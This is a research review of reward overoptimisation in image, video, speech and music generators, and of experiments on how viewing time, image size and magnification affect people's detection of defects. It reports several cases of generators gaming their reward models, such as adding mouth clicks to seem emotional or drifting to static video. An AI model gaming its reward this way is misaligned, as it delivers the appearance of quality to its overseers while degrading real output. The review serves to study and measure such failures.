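Reward models trained on human judgements also have this weakness. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced VideoReward, trained on 182,000 annotations, and warned that the model might keep giving high scores after people saw a marked drop in quality. In tests by Li and colleagues, VideoReward gave its top score to a copy with reduced motion in 76% of cases, and its top motion-quality score to such a copy in 98%. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a drift towards static videos when training with HPSv3, a reward model that learned from still images, and counters it by adding a second reward, for motion.

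### Speech and music

Reward training may similarly improve the quality a speech generator is rewarded for while worsening others. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined a generator trained to sound emotional, using rewards from an emotion-recognition model. The generator learned to raise its reward by producing mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5. The reward-trained version scored higher for emotion than one trained only on emotional recordings (3.65 against 3.52), but lower for naturalness (3.61 against 3.72). The confidence intervals for naturalness overlap, so the decline is uncertain.

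Unfortunately, the study does not report what equipment the listeners used. A faint click might be audible on good headphones but not on a laptop speaker.

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained a generator to speak more slowly by imitating experts who speak to older adults. The generator exaggerated the slow pace, with too many pauses and drawn-out words. The reward model scored generated speech at 3.50 and 3.67 and real recordings at 2.67, yet older listeners rated the reward-trained speech among the worst. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) used a reward for accurate pronunciation, measured by transcribing the output. This reward produced the fewest errors of any version, but it also flattened the pitch towards a monotone, and listeners found the speech unnatural. Listeners might miss either fault in one or two words but should notice it in a few sentences.

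The listening test in one music study may have been too short. *SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) trained a piano generator on a reward model that predicts how much people will enjoy a recording but processes only 10 seconds at a time. Fourteen listeners from a computer science department rated excerpts of about 10 seconds, and the generator scored about 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale after 200 training steps.

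The improvement seems real for the portion of each piece that listeners heard. But they heard no more than the reward model did, so neither their ratings nor its predictions would have reflected a melody's failure to develop over two minutes. The reward model also predicted higher enjoyment for some outputs than for recordings by professional pianists, which Jonason and colleagues take as a sign of the model's limits. When they trained for 1,000 steps and removed the penalty for straying from the original generator, predicted enjoyment rose further and the pieces became much more alike. They did not run a listening test on these pieces.

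### What a glance would reveal

None of these studies compared casual with careful raters, so any sorting of the failures by visibility is a judgement. A plausible one looks like this:

| Failure | Training that led to it | What a person probably needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversaturated colour | HPS and its successors | A glance |
| Words of the prompt in the picture | CLIPScore | A glance |
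| Warped objects, extra limbs | Every reward tested by Hong and colleagues | A glance if large, inspection if small |
| Fine noise | ImageReward | A large display |
| Missing objects or details | VILA | Time to read the prompt |
| Reduced motion | Several video rewards | Playback, since a still frame hides it |
| Mouth clicks | Emotion recognition | Attentive listening, perhaps good equipment |
| Flat pitch or too many pauses | Transcription accuracy; imitation of slow speech | Several seconds of speech |
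| Near-identical outputs | Aesthetic and music rewards | Many outputs side by side |

The table suggests that a casual condition has to fit the expected failure. Raters who see an image for one second could miss a sixth finger, but shortening their look at a still frame doesn't help in studying lost motion. To study lost motion, the casual condition should be something like a preview image or a very short excerpt.

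### Human ratings during training

It is hard to find a published study that collected human ratings of a media generator at several checkpoints of one training run, and there may be none. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and evaluated a series of checkpoints, but they used PickScore, another reward model, instead of human raters. Su and colleagues also used automatic metrics.

People usually judge outputs only after training, when they compare the finished generator with another. For *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), 16 annotators each compared 600 pairs of videos from the generator before and after reward training, and 54% of the judgements were ties. The annotators were asked to check whether the people, objects, actions and relations in the prompt appeared in the video, so they could follow the instructions closely and still ignore a deformed hand. For *Designing Reinforcement Learning for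 Diffusion Models* (2026), eight people compared three reward-training methods without knowing which was which. The paper's own method won 51.4% of the preferences, which the paper cites as a sign that the gains reflect more than overoptimisation. However, all three generators had gone through reward training, so the result cannot show that any of them improved on the original.

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest human study of the problem, with about ten thousand double-blind votes on videos and mixed results. In one experiment, training a generator for 256 iterations with either of two established methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, raised its rewards, but voters preferred the original generator's videos.

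Their main results are less one-sided. They compared every generator with one trained by their own method, DDRL, in eight settings. In seven of them, the untrained generator lost to DDRL by a wider margin than the DanceGRPO-trained one did, which suggests that DanceGRPO had often improved the videos. The comparison is indirect, and the amount of training or the choice of settings may explain the difference. The votes come from before and after training, so they cannot show when quality peaked or whether people would have judged the videos differently after a quick look.

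Li and colleagues report that 25 raters watched two looping videos side by side and had to view each for at least five seconds. In 96% of votes, the raters chose the original over a copy with every second frame missing. Even a mild loss of smooth motion was easy to see under those conditions. But seeing the intact clip next to the damaged one makes the difference easier to spot. The damage was also artificial, and the raters never rated the output of a trained checkpoint.

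Li and colleagues also asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the quality of another set of clips from 1 to 7. It gave the originals an average of 5.29 and the copies with every second frame missing 5.38. An automatic judge can therefore miss a defect that nearly every human viewer sees. Most of the evidence that reward training damages generated media comes from automatic metrics or researchers' own inspection of samples. This evidence shows that both obvious and easily missed defects occur, but not how far casual and careful ratings would move apart as training proceeds.

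## Experiments that vary how long people look

Comparing casual and careful ratings can reveal hidden defects only if people notice more when they look longer and change their ratings as a result. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. In some experiments, people look at images for different lengths of time and say whether each one is real or generated. In others, they rate how much they like each image or how beautiful it is. More time clearly helps people recognise generated images, but it has little effect on how much they like an image.

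### Recognising generated images

*HYPE* (2019) introduced a way to measure a generator's realism by how long people need to see its images. The judges were workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, who first had to classify 65% of a set of test images correctly. The timed version works like this:

1. After a short countdown, an image flashes up for a set time. Half the images are real and half are generated.
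2. Four distorted noise patterns, called masks, follow in quick succession. They prevent afterimages and stop the worker from processing the picture after it has gone.
3. The worker answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether the answer was right.
4. If the worker keeps answering correctly, the next image appears for less time. After a mistake, it appears for longer.

This procedure, called an adaptive staircase, estimates the shortest exposure at which a person can still do the task well. Each worker completes three runs, and the score is the average of the most frequent exposure time from each run. A higher score means more realistic images. For large face images generated by StyleGAN, the score was 363 milliseconds with a setting that trades variety for quality and 241 milliseconds without it.

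In the untimed version, workers classify 50 real and 50 generated images and can look for as long as they like. The score is their error rate, so 50% means they cannot tell the two apart.

On a set of small face images, both versions ranked StyleGAN first and an older generator, ProGAN, second. The timed version could not separate the two weakest generators, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, because people recognised images from both as fake at the shortest exposure in the test. The untimed version separated them, with people making errors on 10.0% of the images in BEGAN's test and 3.8% in WGAN-GP's.

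People may not have needed a long look to see which generator was worse. The timed score had reached its minimum, and an even shorter exposure might have separated the two. This floor effect can also spoil a comparison of casual and careful ratings. The developers could not try a shorter exposure because web browsers do not display such brief images reliably. Subtracting one version's score from the other's would not measure a casual-careful gap, because different people took part in each version and one score is in milliseconds while the other is a percentage.

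*HYPE* also includes scores for StyleGAN at three stages of training, and the scores rose as training went on. However, StyleGAN was trained to imitate photographs, without a reward model.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* measured the effect of viewing time more directly. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors to a public website judged 450 generated images and 149 real photographs. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly chose how long to show each new image and told the visitor about any time limit beforehand.

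| Display time | Generated images correctly identified | Share of generated images with accuracy at or below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| No limit | about 82% | 17% |

Half of the improvement came in the first four extra seconds, and almost none came after 20 seconds. People's accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% at 1 second to 77% at 5 seconds and then levelled off. If extra time had merely made them more suspicious, they would have mistaken more real photographs for fakes.

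The last column is harder to interpret because the paper describes these images in one place as identified below chance, and in another as misclassified "at rates consistent with random guessing". The second description fits the averages better. If people had scored below 50% on 43% of the images, they would have needed about 89% or more on the rest to average 72%. That is unlikely, because the researchers had removed the easiest images. The 43% probably includes many images on which people did slightly better than chance.

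Extra viewing time helped more with functional flaws than with anatomical or stylistic ones. Functional flaws are objects that could not work or that people held in implausible ways. The researchers labelled the flaws in 218 of the harder images. Between 1 second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional flaws, by 11% on images with anatomical flaws, and by 11% on images with stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin. One image with functional flaws showed a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings, and only 54% of answers identified it as generated. Hong and colleagues also found warped rackets among the artifacts after reward training.

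Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, so people may not get to them even when they have time. These flaws appeared in 59% of the labelled images, but only 21% of participants' comments explaining their answers mentioned them. Anatomical flaws appeared in 51% of the images, and 61% of the comments mentioned them. The comparison is rough because the comments cover more images than the labels do, and a language model sorted the comments. Still, it suggests that even people with unlimited time check for anatomical flaws before functional ones.

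The choice of images probably exaggerates how much extra viewing time would help with a generator's ordinary output. The researchers made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance. They then excluded 68 generated images and four photographs that people had identified correctly more than 90% of the time. An unselected set would contain more flaws that people can see within a second, so extra time would help less. But training a generator on quick votes also favours images that look good at first glance, so that generator's output may resemble the selected images more than the discarded ones.

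The researchers collected their data in 2024, using images from Midjourney 5 and 6, Adobe Firefly Image 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to images made in late 2026.

Extra time doesn't help people spot every kind of fake. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, showed 38 people 112 images of faces at six durations between 17 milliseconds and 1 second. Even at the shortest duration, people identified more than 83% of the Stable Diffusion faces as fake. They recognised only about 20% of images in which software had swapped one person's face for another's, and about 7% of StyleGAN faces. With longer views, accuracy rose for the swapped faces but fell for the StyleGAN faces.

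People took nearly all the StyleGAN faces for real, and looking longer apparently made them more convinced. Under the simple model described earlier, casual and careful raters would notice equally few of the flaws in these faces, so the gap between their ratings would not reveal those flaws. However, the longest view lasted only a second, and people might do better with 20 seconds. Eye tracking showed that they looked mainly at the nose in every type of image, so they could easily have missed a flaw in an ear or the background.

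### Liking and beauty

Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017), in *Beauty at a glance*, tested whether people need time to feel that something is beautiful. Each of 21 participants completed 20 trials, in which they looked at an image or sucked a sweet for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds. The images ranged from IKEA furniture to pictures that participants had chosen themselves as "movingly beautiful". Participants reported their pleasure continuously, by spreading two fingers on a touchscreen, until 90 seconds had passed. They then rated on a four-point scale whether they had felt beauty.

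Pleasure was as strong after a 1-second view as after a 30-second one. Beauty ratings rose very slightly with duration (r = 0.10, or about 1% of the variation) but depended far more on the image.

Participants who saw an image for only one second could still think about it for much longer. Brielmann and colleagues fitted a curve to the pleasure ratings. While an image is on the screen, pleasure after *t* seconds is

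R(t) = r_steady − (r_steady − r_initial) · e^(−t/τ),

where r_initial is the starting level, r_steady is the level that pleasure approaches and τ is about 2.5 seconds. After one second, pleasure has covered only 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, of the distance to its steady level. Yet pleasure from the 1-second images kept rising after they disappeared, presumably because people were still contemplating them. They saw a blank screen instead of a mask, and had almost a minute and a half before they gave their beauty rating. Someone who glances at a thumbnail and has to vote at once may react differently.

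Viewing time may matter more when exposures are very short. In earlier experiments that Brielmann and colleagues reviewed, lengthening a view between 100 and 500 milliseconds either had no effect on liking or increased it slightly, typically by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for every extra 100 milliseconds. The effect must level off at longer durations, because at that rate people would like an image four points more after 5 seconds than after 1 second, and the longer experiment found no such increase. Where the effect occurs, it makes the casual-careful gap slightly negative, because people like a picture more after a longer look.

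*Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* (Nara, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people rated the beauty of 100 photographs of natural scenes after seeing each for 100 milliseconds. In an earlier study, another group had rated the same photographs after seeing each for 1,450 milliseconds. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.93.

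The experiment made close agreement fairly easy. It used 50 pairs of scenes, each with one very beautiful scene and one that was not, and Nara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have found such differences easy to see. Participants also saw every photograph seven times. After each brief view they had more than a second to think before answering, apparently with no mask to interrupt them.

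More importantly, a correlation doesn't measure a shift in the average rating. If everyone who saw the photographs briefly had rated each one a point higher, the correlation would be the same, but the gap between casual and careful ratings would be one point larger.

Schwabe, Menzel and colleagues (2018) compared average ratings across viewing times in *Gist Perception of Image Composition in Abstract Artworks*. They divided 105 people into five groups. Four groups saw each image for 17, 50, 200 or 3,000 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the fifth had no time limit. The images were 20 abstract drawings and 20 scrambled versions, in which a computer had moved each drawing's elements to random positions. Participants rated how ordered, harmonious, interesting and pleasing each image was, on a scale from 1 to 10. Viewing time had no significant effect on any of the four average ratings.

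How well ratings after short and long views agreed depended on the question people were asked. Agreement was strongest for "ordered". The images that people rated as ordered after 50 milliseconds were largely the ones that other people rated as ordered after 3 seconds. For "pleasing", the 3-second ratings correlated with the 50-millisecond ratings but not with the 200-millisecond ones, which is hard to explain unless the ratings are unstable.

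This experiment has the same structure as the proposed test, with original and scrambled drawings in place of early and late checkpoints. People rated the originals as more ordered, and the size of that advantage varied with exposure time (p = 0.005). The difference in "pleasing" ratings did not vary significantly with exposure time. The same people rating the same images can therefore show a significant difference in differences on one question but not on another.

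Unlimited time did not lead to careful viewing. Schwabe and colleagues asked participants to follow their gut feeling, and those without a time limit answered in 2.8 seconds on average. A careful condition probably needs a minimum viewing time or a task that gives people a reason to keep looking.

Viewing time does sometimes affect liking. Brieber, Forster and Leder (2018), in *On the Mutual Relation Between Art Experience and Viewing Time*, had three groups of psychology students look at artworks for 5, 17 or 30 seconds. The 17-second group appreciated them most. With these artworks, a casual-careful comparison would give a negative gap between 5 and 17 seconds but a positive one between 17 and 30. The result can therefore depend on which two durations the experimenter picks.

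### Vivid colour and kitsch

Reward training often makes colours more vivid, so it matters whether people tire of vivid colour when they look longer. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (2020), Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues took 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings with muted colours and made a second version of each with 50–80% more saturation. The participants were 72 psychology students and 75 students of art history or design, whom the researchers counted as experts. They first saw each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and rated how much they liked it from 0 to 100. They then saw the same images again with no time limit.

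| Group | Mean liking after 100 ms | Mean liking with no limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay viewers | 47.3 | 48.5 | −1.2 |
| Experts | 48.8 | 50.2 | −1.4 |

Viewing time had no significant main effect. Lay viewers preferred the more saturated versions (49.4 against 46.5), while experts liked both about equally (49.2 against 49.8). If lay viewers like vivid colour as much after a long look as after a short one, it raises their casual and careful ratings equally and doesn't change the gap between them.

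The data do not quite establish this. Saturation, viewing time and expertise also interacted significantly, which means that extra time changed the effect of saturation differently in the two groups. But the follow-up tests examined saturation and viewing time separately within each group, so they do not show whether lay viewers' preference for vivid colour grew or faded as they looked.

A bigger limitation is that the brief views always came first. People had already seen and rated every image before they could look for as long as they wanted. Familiarity might have raised their ratings while closer inspection lowered them, leaving almost no change overall. Some people may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Rating an image repeatedly can also change how much people like it. In an experiment from *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like challenging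 portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely becoming familiar with them.

Reymond and colleagues also found that liking after brief and unlimited views correlated at about 0.83 for lay viewers and 0.7 for experts. They take this as a sign that first impressions last, especially among lay viewers. But each data point is one person's average over many paintings, so the correlation mainly shows that people who gave higher ratings after brief views also did so after unlimited ones. They could have completely changed their minds about which paintings they preferred without affecting the correlation.

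Liking ratings also did not capture some reactions. With unlimited time, experts found the saturated paintings more confusing than the originals (2.05 against 1.80 on a five-point scale), even though they liked the two about equally.

There is some evidence that experts like immediately appealing pictures less when they look for longer. Reymond and colleagues describe an experiment with kitsch paintings, which have bright, highly saturated colours. People with more knowledge of art liked these paintings less after 500 or 6,000 milliseconds than after 100. The original source is *The Kitsch Switch* (2020), by Pelowski, Cabbai and others, and Pelowski worked on both studies.

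Of these results, this one comes closest to what the casual-careful comparison predicts. The pictures were attractive at first sight and less so on a longer look, although they had no defects. If reward training pushed a generator towards kitsch, the gap between casual and careful ratings might grow for raters who know about art and stay the same for those who don't. The decline had begun by half a second, so a one-second casual condition might be too long to capture the initial enthusiasm.

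Seeing such paintings repeatedly doesn't necessarily make people like them more. Meskin, Moore and colleagues showed people works by Kinkade and by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, several times, and concluded that a work's quality matters more than how often people have seen it.

### Why time affects noticing more than liking

People can take in much of what makes a picture attractive almost at once. *Swipes and Saves* (Leder, Hakala and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how people judge phone photographs. It proposes that people first check pictures quickly as they swipe, using visible qualities such as darkness or poor focus, and that slower decisions, such as which picture to keep or share, draw more on content, framing and personal meaning. This is a working hypothesis, but it fits the finding that liking changes little after the first second.

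Recognising a generated image differs from rating how much you like it, because a single detail can decide the answer. For one picture in the photorealism experiment, accuracy rose from 27% at 1 second to 70% at 20 seconds. Someone who eventually spots an impossible object changes their answer from "real" to "generated", but the same discovery might lower their liking rating by one point out of seven or leave it unchanged.

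The choice of pictures may also explain much of the contrast. The experiments on liking used paintings, drawings and photographs made by people, so the pictures had no defects such as fused hands. In the simple model, pictures without defects have a gap of zero however long people look. These experiments can therefore help estimate the gap before defects accumulate, but they cannot show how people's liking changes when they find a defect.

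The two explanations lead to different predictions for reward training. If people barely mind small flaws, the gap in liking between short and long viewing should stay small even when the generator produces many. If the earlier experiments found little change because their images had nothing more to discover, the gap should grow as flaws accumulate. To test this, researchers would need to collect liking ratings for flawed generated images at different viewing times.

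### How large a gap to expect

Reymond and colleagues found gaps of −1.2 and −1.4 points, which would be less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. So for ordinary pictures, the starting gap due to viewing time alone is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. Also shrinking the images could change this.

The results from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* give a rough idea of how much the gap might grow. Some of the correct answers in that experiment must have been lucky guesses. At 1 second, people called 72% of generated images generated, but they also called 28% of real photographs generated. Suppose that people who noticed nothing wrong with a generated image guessed "generated" 28% of the time. The share of views in which they did notice something is then

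(0.72 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.61.

At 20 seconds, the corresponding figures are 82% and about 23%, which gives 0.77. The longer look therefore adds about 0.16.

Now let *f* be the share of images with a flaw of this kind, and let *w* be the number of points that a rater deducts after noticing it. The flaws contribute

f × 0.16 × w

to the casual-careful gap. If training raises *f* from 20% to 60% and a noticed flaw costs one point, the gap grows by only 0.06 points. If it costs three points, the gap grows by 0.19. Even if a longer look added 0.43, the rise in accuracy for the picture that went from 27% to 70%, the increase would be about 0.5 points. These are illustrative figures, and a study would need a lot of ratings to detect the smaller ones.

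Asking raters whether they see anything wrong with an image would avoid the uncertainty about *w*. In the same example, the gap between how often careful and casual raters report a flaw would grow by about six percentage points, however much the flaws bothered them. But a developer who wants to know whether the images have become less enjoyable still has to ask about liking. Raters who expect a question about flaws will probably search for them even during a brief look, so it would be safer to ask separate groups the two questions.

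## Experiments that vary image size and magnification

A rater with unlimited time still cannot see a detail that is too small on the screen. How large it looks depends on how many pixels it covers, how big each pixel is and how far away the viewer sits. Together these determine its visual angle, the angle that the detail spans at the eye:

visual angle = 2 × arctan(width on the screen / (2 × viewing distance)).

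A thumb held at arm's length spans about two degrees.

### A malformed hand at two sizes

Suppose that a generator draws someone with six fingers on one hand. The picture is 1,024 pixels wide and the hand 96, so each finger, together with the gap beside it, takes up 16 pixels. Galinska, Pogodzinski and Lenssen (2026), in *CSFlow*, assume that a typical laptop has pixels 0.0114 cm wide and that people view it from 50 cm. At full size on such a screen, the hand spans

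2 × arctan(96 × 0.0114 / (2 × 50)) = 1.25 degrees.

In a thumbnail 128 pixels wide, everything shrinks by a factor of eight.

| Presentation | Width of picture | Hand | One finger and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail on the laptop | 1.5 cm | 0.16° | 0.03° |
| Full size on the laptop | 11.7 cm | 1.25° | 0.21° |
| Full width of a 6.5 cm phone screen, 30 cm away | 6.5 cm | 1.16° | 0.19° |

The thumbnail obscures the sixth finger in two ways. Shrinking the file merges each block of 64 pixels into one, which leaves a finger and its gap two pixels across, so they tend to blur together. People also need more contrast to see fine patterns. By the contrast-sensitivity formula that Galinska and colleagues use, stripes spaced like the fingers in the thumbnail need roughly 45 times as much contrast as stripes spaced like those in the full-size image. Halving the viewing distance doubles the visual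 angle but cannot recover the lost pixels.

A hand in a generated image looks nearly as large on a phone as on a laptop because people hold phones closer. Asking raters to use a phone therefore doesn't guarantee a casual condition. The detail they can see depends on how large the picture looks, and a phone that shows it at full width can reveal almost as much as a laptop.

### What evaluators usually control

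Researchers tend to control viewing conditions loosely, even when their work is about human vision. *CSFlow*, for example, describes a way to make image generators focus on details of the sizes that people see best, and the calculation requires an assumed pixel size and viewing distance. When Galinska and colleagues tested the method on people, they showed every picture at 512 × 512 pixels and asked participants to use a laptop or a larger display, but did not otherwise control the viewing conditions.

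On the laptop in the example, such a picture spans 6.7 degrees. On a 24-inch monitor with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, viewed from 60 cm, it spans about 13.5 degrees, so one participant could have seen every detail twice as large as another did.

Differences in picture size between participants do little harm when people compare two generators, because each participant sees both pictures at the same size. In the *CSFlow* study, 49 participants made 393 comparisons and preferred the new method's picture in 65% of them. Size differences would be a bigger problem in a comparison of casual and careful ratings, where some "casual" raters might see larger pictures than some "careful" ones.

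Old ratings are also hard to reuse for this purpose. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) warns that experimenters may scale pictures down for display, so the stored file's size may not be the size raters saw.

### Making small flaws easier to see

Researchers who study image compression have developed ways to make people more sensitive to small flaws. Compression can leave faint blur or blockiness that ordinary ratings fail to pick up. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, tested three ways to "boost" such damage:

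- **Zoom:** crop the picture to half its width and height, then enlarge the crop by a factor of two.
- **Amplification:** double the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in the original. If compression darkened a pixel from 100 to 97, the boosted picture shows 94.
- **Flicker:** alternate the damaged picture with the original in the same place, swapping them eight times a second, so that any difference flashes.

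Participants saw two damaged versions of a photograph with the original between them, and chose the version that looked more like the original. When the images flickered, they instead chose the side that flickered more. They could also answer "not sure".

Men et al. converted the answers into just noticeable differences, or JNDs. Two pictures are one JND apart if a person has a 50% chance of perceiving the difference. People who don't perceive it have to guess and are right half the time, so a difference of one JND produces 75% correct answers.

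The experiment used 10 photographs and seven kinds of damage, including blur, noise and compression, each at 12 strengths. In the table below, a "not sure" answer counts as half correct.

| Boosting | Strongest damage, in JNDs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 77% |
| Zoom | about 4 | 80% |
| Flicker | about 5 | 85% |
| Zoom, amplification and flicker | about 9 | 86% |

Boosting helped most with the faintest damage. At the lowest strength, people could barely tell a damaged picture from the original without boosting (52% correct), but they were right 88% of the time with all three methods. They also answered slightly faster, in 2.0 seconds on average instead of 2.3. Better presentation can help people detect more damage without giving them longer to look.

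Boosting can also save a lot of money. In a further experiment with motion blur, 300 to 400 boosted answers per photograph measured the damage as precisely as 10,000 plain ones.

The committee behind the JPEG image format has adopted a similar method, called JPEG AIC-3. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024) describes how the experimenter crops each picture, enlarges it by a factor of two, doubles its pixel differences from the original, and then alternates it with the original every 100 milliseconds (10 Hz). *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) lists the method as an international standard, ISO/IEC 29170-3.

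Testolina and colleagues tested boosting on 250 compressed pictures made from five originals. Boosting roughly doubled the measured damage, and people reached 75% correct at about half the compression strength needed without it. The gain was smaller than the nearly threefold gain in the earlier study, perhaps because the plain version was already more sensitive. Participants could hold down a button to swap the compressed picture for the original in the same place.

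Even this procedure did not ensure that people paid attention. The researchers kept a batch only if at least 70% of the answers to its easiest questions, which compared the original with the most heavily compressed version, were correct. Only 615 of the 1,166 boosted batches passed. In a comparison of casual and careful ratings, inattentive raters in the careful condition would make the gap look smaller than it is.

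### Why researchers convert the results back

A boosted score describes a picture that no ordinary viewer will see. Damage that measures two JNDs after enlargement, amplification and flicker may be barely noticeable in normal use. Both research groups therefore collected some plain comparisons as well and used them to convert the boosted scores to the plain scale. Testolina and colleagues fitted the curve

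plain score = ax + bx²,

where x is the boosted score. They chose a and b separately for each combination of photograph and compression method because the effect of boosting varies. In the experiment by Men and colleagues, for instance, zoom and flicker together stretched a range of 3 JNDs to 7 for jitter, which shifts pixels at random, but only to 5.5 for blurred colours.

A casual-careful comparison should not convert its ratings in this way, because mapping careful ratings onto casual ones would remove the difference that the comparison is meant to measure. Conversion suits compression researchers because they want to know how a picture looks in plain view, and boosting lets them measure that more precisely.

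If careful raters saw every picture at ten times its normal size, they would probably find malformed eyelashes and pores in most portraits. The gap between casual and careful ratings could then grow during training because of defects that no user would notice. It would be more sensible to show careful raters the pictures at the largest size at which people normally view them.

### What works without an original

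Amplification and flicker need an original that matches the damaged picture pixel by pixel, and a picture generated from text has none. Programs that edit photographs are a partial exception, because the areas that an edit should leave unchanged have an original. With pictures generated from text, a developer could alternate the pictures that an early and a late checkpoint made from the same prompt and random starting point. But the two may differ in composition, and the flicker would reveal improvements as well as damage.

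A compressed picture can also differ from the original without looking flawed. Jenadeleh and colleagues note that compression methods based on machine learning can add plausible details that weren't in the original. Flicker would expose a false pattern on a brick wall, but someone who saw only the compressed picture might find nothing wrong with it.

Zoom can be used on generated pictures, which have no original. But zoom alone raised the share of correct answers only from 77% to 80%, and participants could still see the original beside the damaged versions, so the benefit for generated pictures could be quite different. Men and colleagues also chose by hand which parts to enlarge, and a crop centred on a six-fingered hand would draw the rater's attention to the flaw. Letting raters zoom in wherever they like avoids this, but gives less control over what they see.

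Reference photographs can sometimes replace the missing original. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026), six annotators judged whether generated pictures matched the landmarks, artistic styles or named characters and products in their prompts. They answered "unsure" 63% of the time, and a larger display would not have helped someone who didn't know what the landmark looked like. When they could see three reference pictures, the rate fell to 2.5%.

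### Do people simply prefer larger pictures?

Enlarging a picture may change its rating even if the picture has no defects. Straub (2015), in *Größer ist besser!* ("Bigger is better!"), a thesis at the University of Vienna, showed people artworks and other pictures in two sizes. Viewers found the larger ones more emotionally arousing. They also liked the larger ones more in one experiment, but size made no difference to liking in another.

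Straub also describes earlier research in which people preferred larger abstract symbols and rated neutral words more positively when the type was larger. Extra detail probably doesn't explain either result, because enlarging a symbol or a word reveals no new detail.

*Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compared several databases of rated images and found that ratings rise with image size. This is weaker evidence, because the larger images were different pictures from the smaller ones and may have been better. Size here also refers to the image file, and may not match the size on the rater's screen.

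Chen, Deza and Konkle (2022) report in *How big should this object be?* that people prefer to see large objects such as cars at larger sizes and small objects such as cups at smaller ones. The wording of the question may matter. Linsen, Leyssen and colleagues (2011) write in *Aesthetic preferences in the size of images of real-world objects* that people asked which size "looks best" might choose either the most pleasing picture or the one that looks most like the real object.

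To see how such preferences affect the casual-careful gap, let *m* be the number of points that a picture gains merely from being larger in the careful condition. The simple model from earlier then becomes

gap = (p_careful − p_casual) d − m.

A constant *m* drops out of the difference in differences, but *m* can change if training changes what a generator draws. Suppose hidden defects add 0.5 points to the gap, and a shift from small objects to landscapes raises *m* from 0.1 to 0.4. The measured gap then grows by only 0.2. The opposite shift could widen the gap without any new defects. Ratings of ordinary photographs with similar subjects, shown at both sizes, would give an estimate of *m*.

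### Marking defects instead of rating pictures

Researchers can also study careful inspection by having people mark the defects they find. Eldesokey and colleagues compared this with ordinary ratings. They used three generators to make pictures from 30 prompts that often cause artifacts. Six professional annotators first rated each picture from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artifacts. They also painted over the flawed areas with a digital brush, and each picture's score was the share of its pixels they marked.

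| Measure | Rating from 1 to 5 | Brush marking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Extreme disagreement | 62.2% | 0% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Extreme disagreement" is the share of pictures for which the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 40% of the scale. For ratings, Eldesokey and colleagues set this threshold at two points.

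The fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because on the brush scale two annotators disagree "extremely" only if their marked areas differ by 40% of the whole picture. The six-fingered hand in the earlier example covers less than 1% of its picture. If one annotator painted over the entire hand and another marked nothing, they would disagree completely about the defect, but their marked areas would differ by less than 1% of the picture. Such small areas seem to be typical, since the artifact scores in a later test of four generators imply that annotators marked less than 1% of the pixels on average.

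The rise in alpha is better evidence that marking makes annotators more consistent, because alpha compares their disagreements with the overall variation in scores. Its 95% confidence interval is wide for the brush (0.56 to 0.89) but does not overlap with the interval for ratings (0.27 to 0.50). However, the size of a marked area does not measure how much the defect bothers people, since a slightly blurred background could take up far more of the image than an extra finger.

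In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked people to inspect pictures much more thoroughly. The researchers used Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX to generate the pictures from complicated prompts, with several objects or people interacting. In the main study, 29 participants each examined 600 of these pictures, clicked on each defect and chose a reason from a list. They could also report a problem with the picture as a whole. Each participant spent about 10 hours, or roughly a minute per picture.

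After excluding six unreliable participants, Hu and colleagues classed 154 of the 600 pictures as free of defects. Only 18 of those showed people or hands, although about half of the 600 did. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so pictures from everyday prompts would probably have fewer defects. The study had no casual condition and collected no overall ratings, so it cannot show how many defects casual raters would have missed or how much the defects would have lowered a rating.

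Asking people to mark defects changes their task as well as their attention. Someone who expects flaws may report them even when there are none. In another experiment, Men and colleagues asked people to rate the damage in a picture shown beside the original, from 0 for "imperceptible" to 4 for "very annoying". Some of the pictures were exact copies of the original, yet their average score was above 1. The researchers suggest that participants had come to expect damage and hesitated to say that they saw none.

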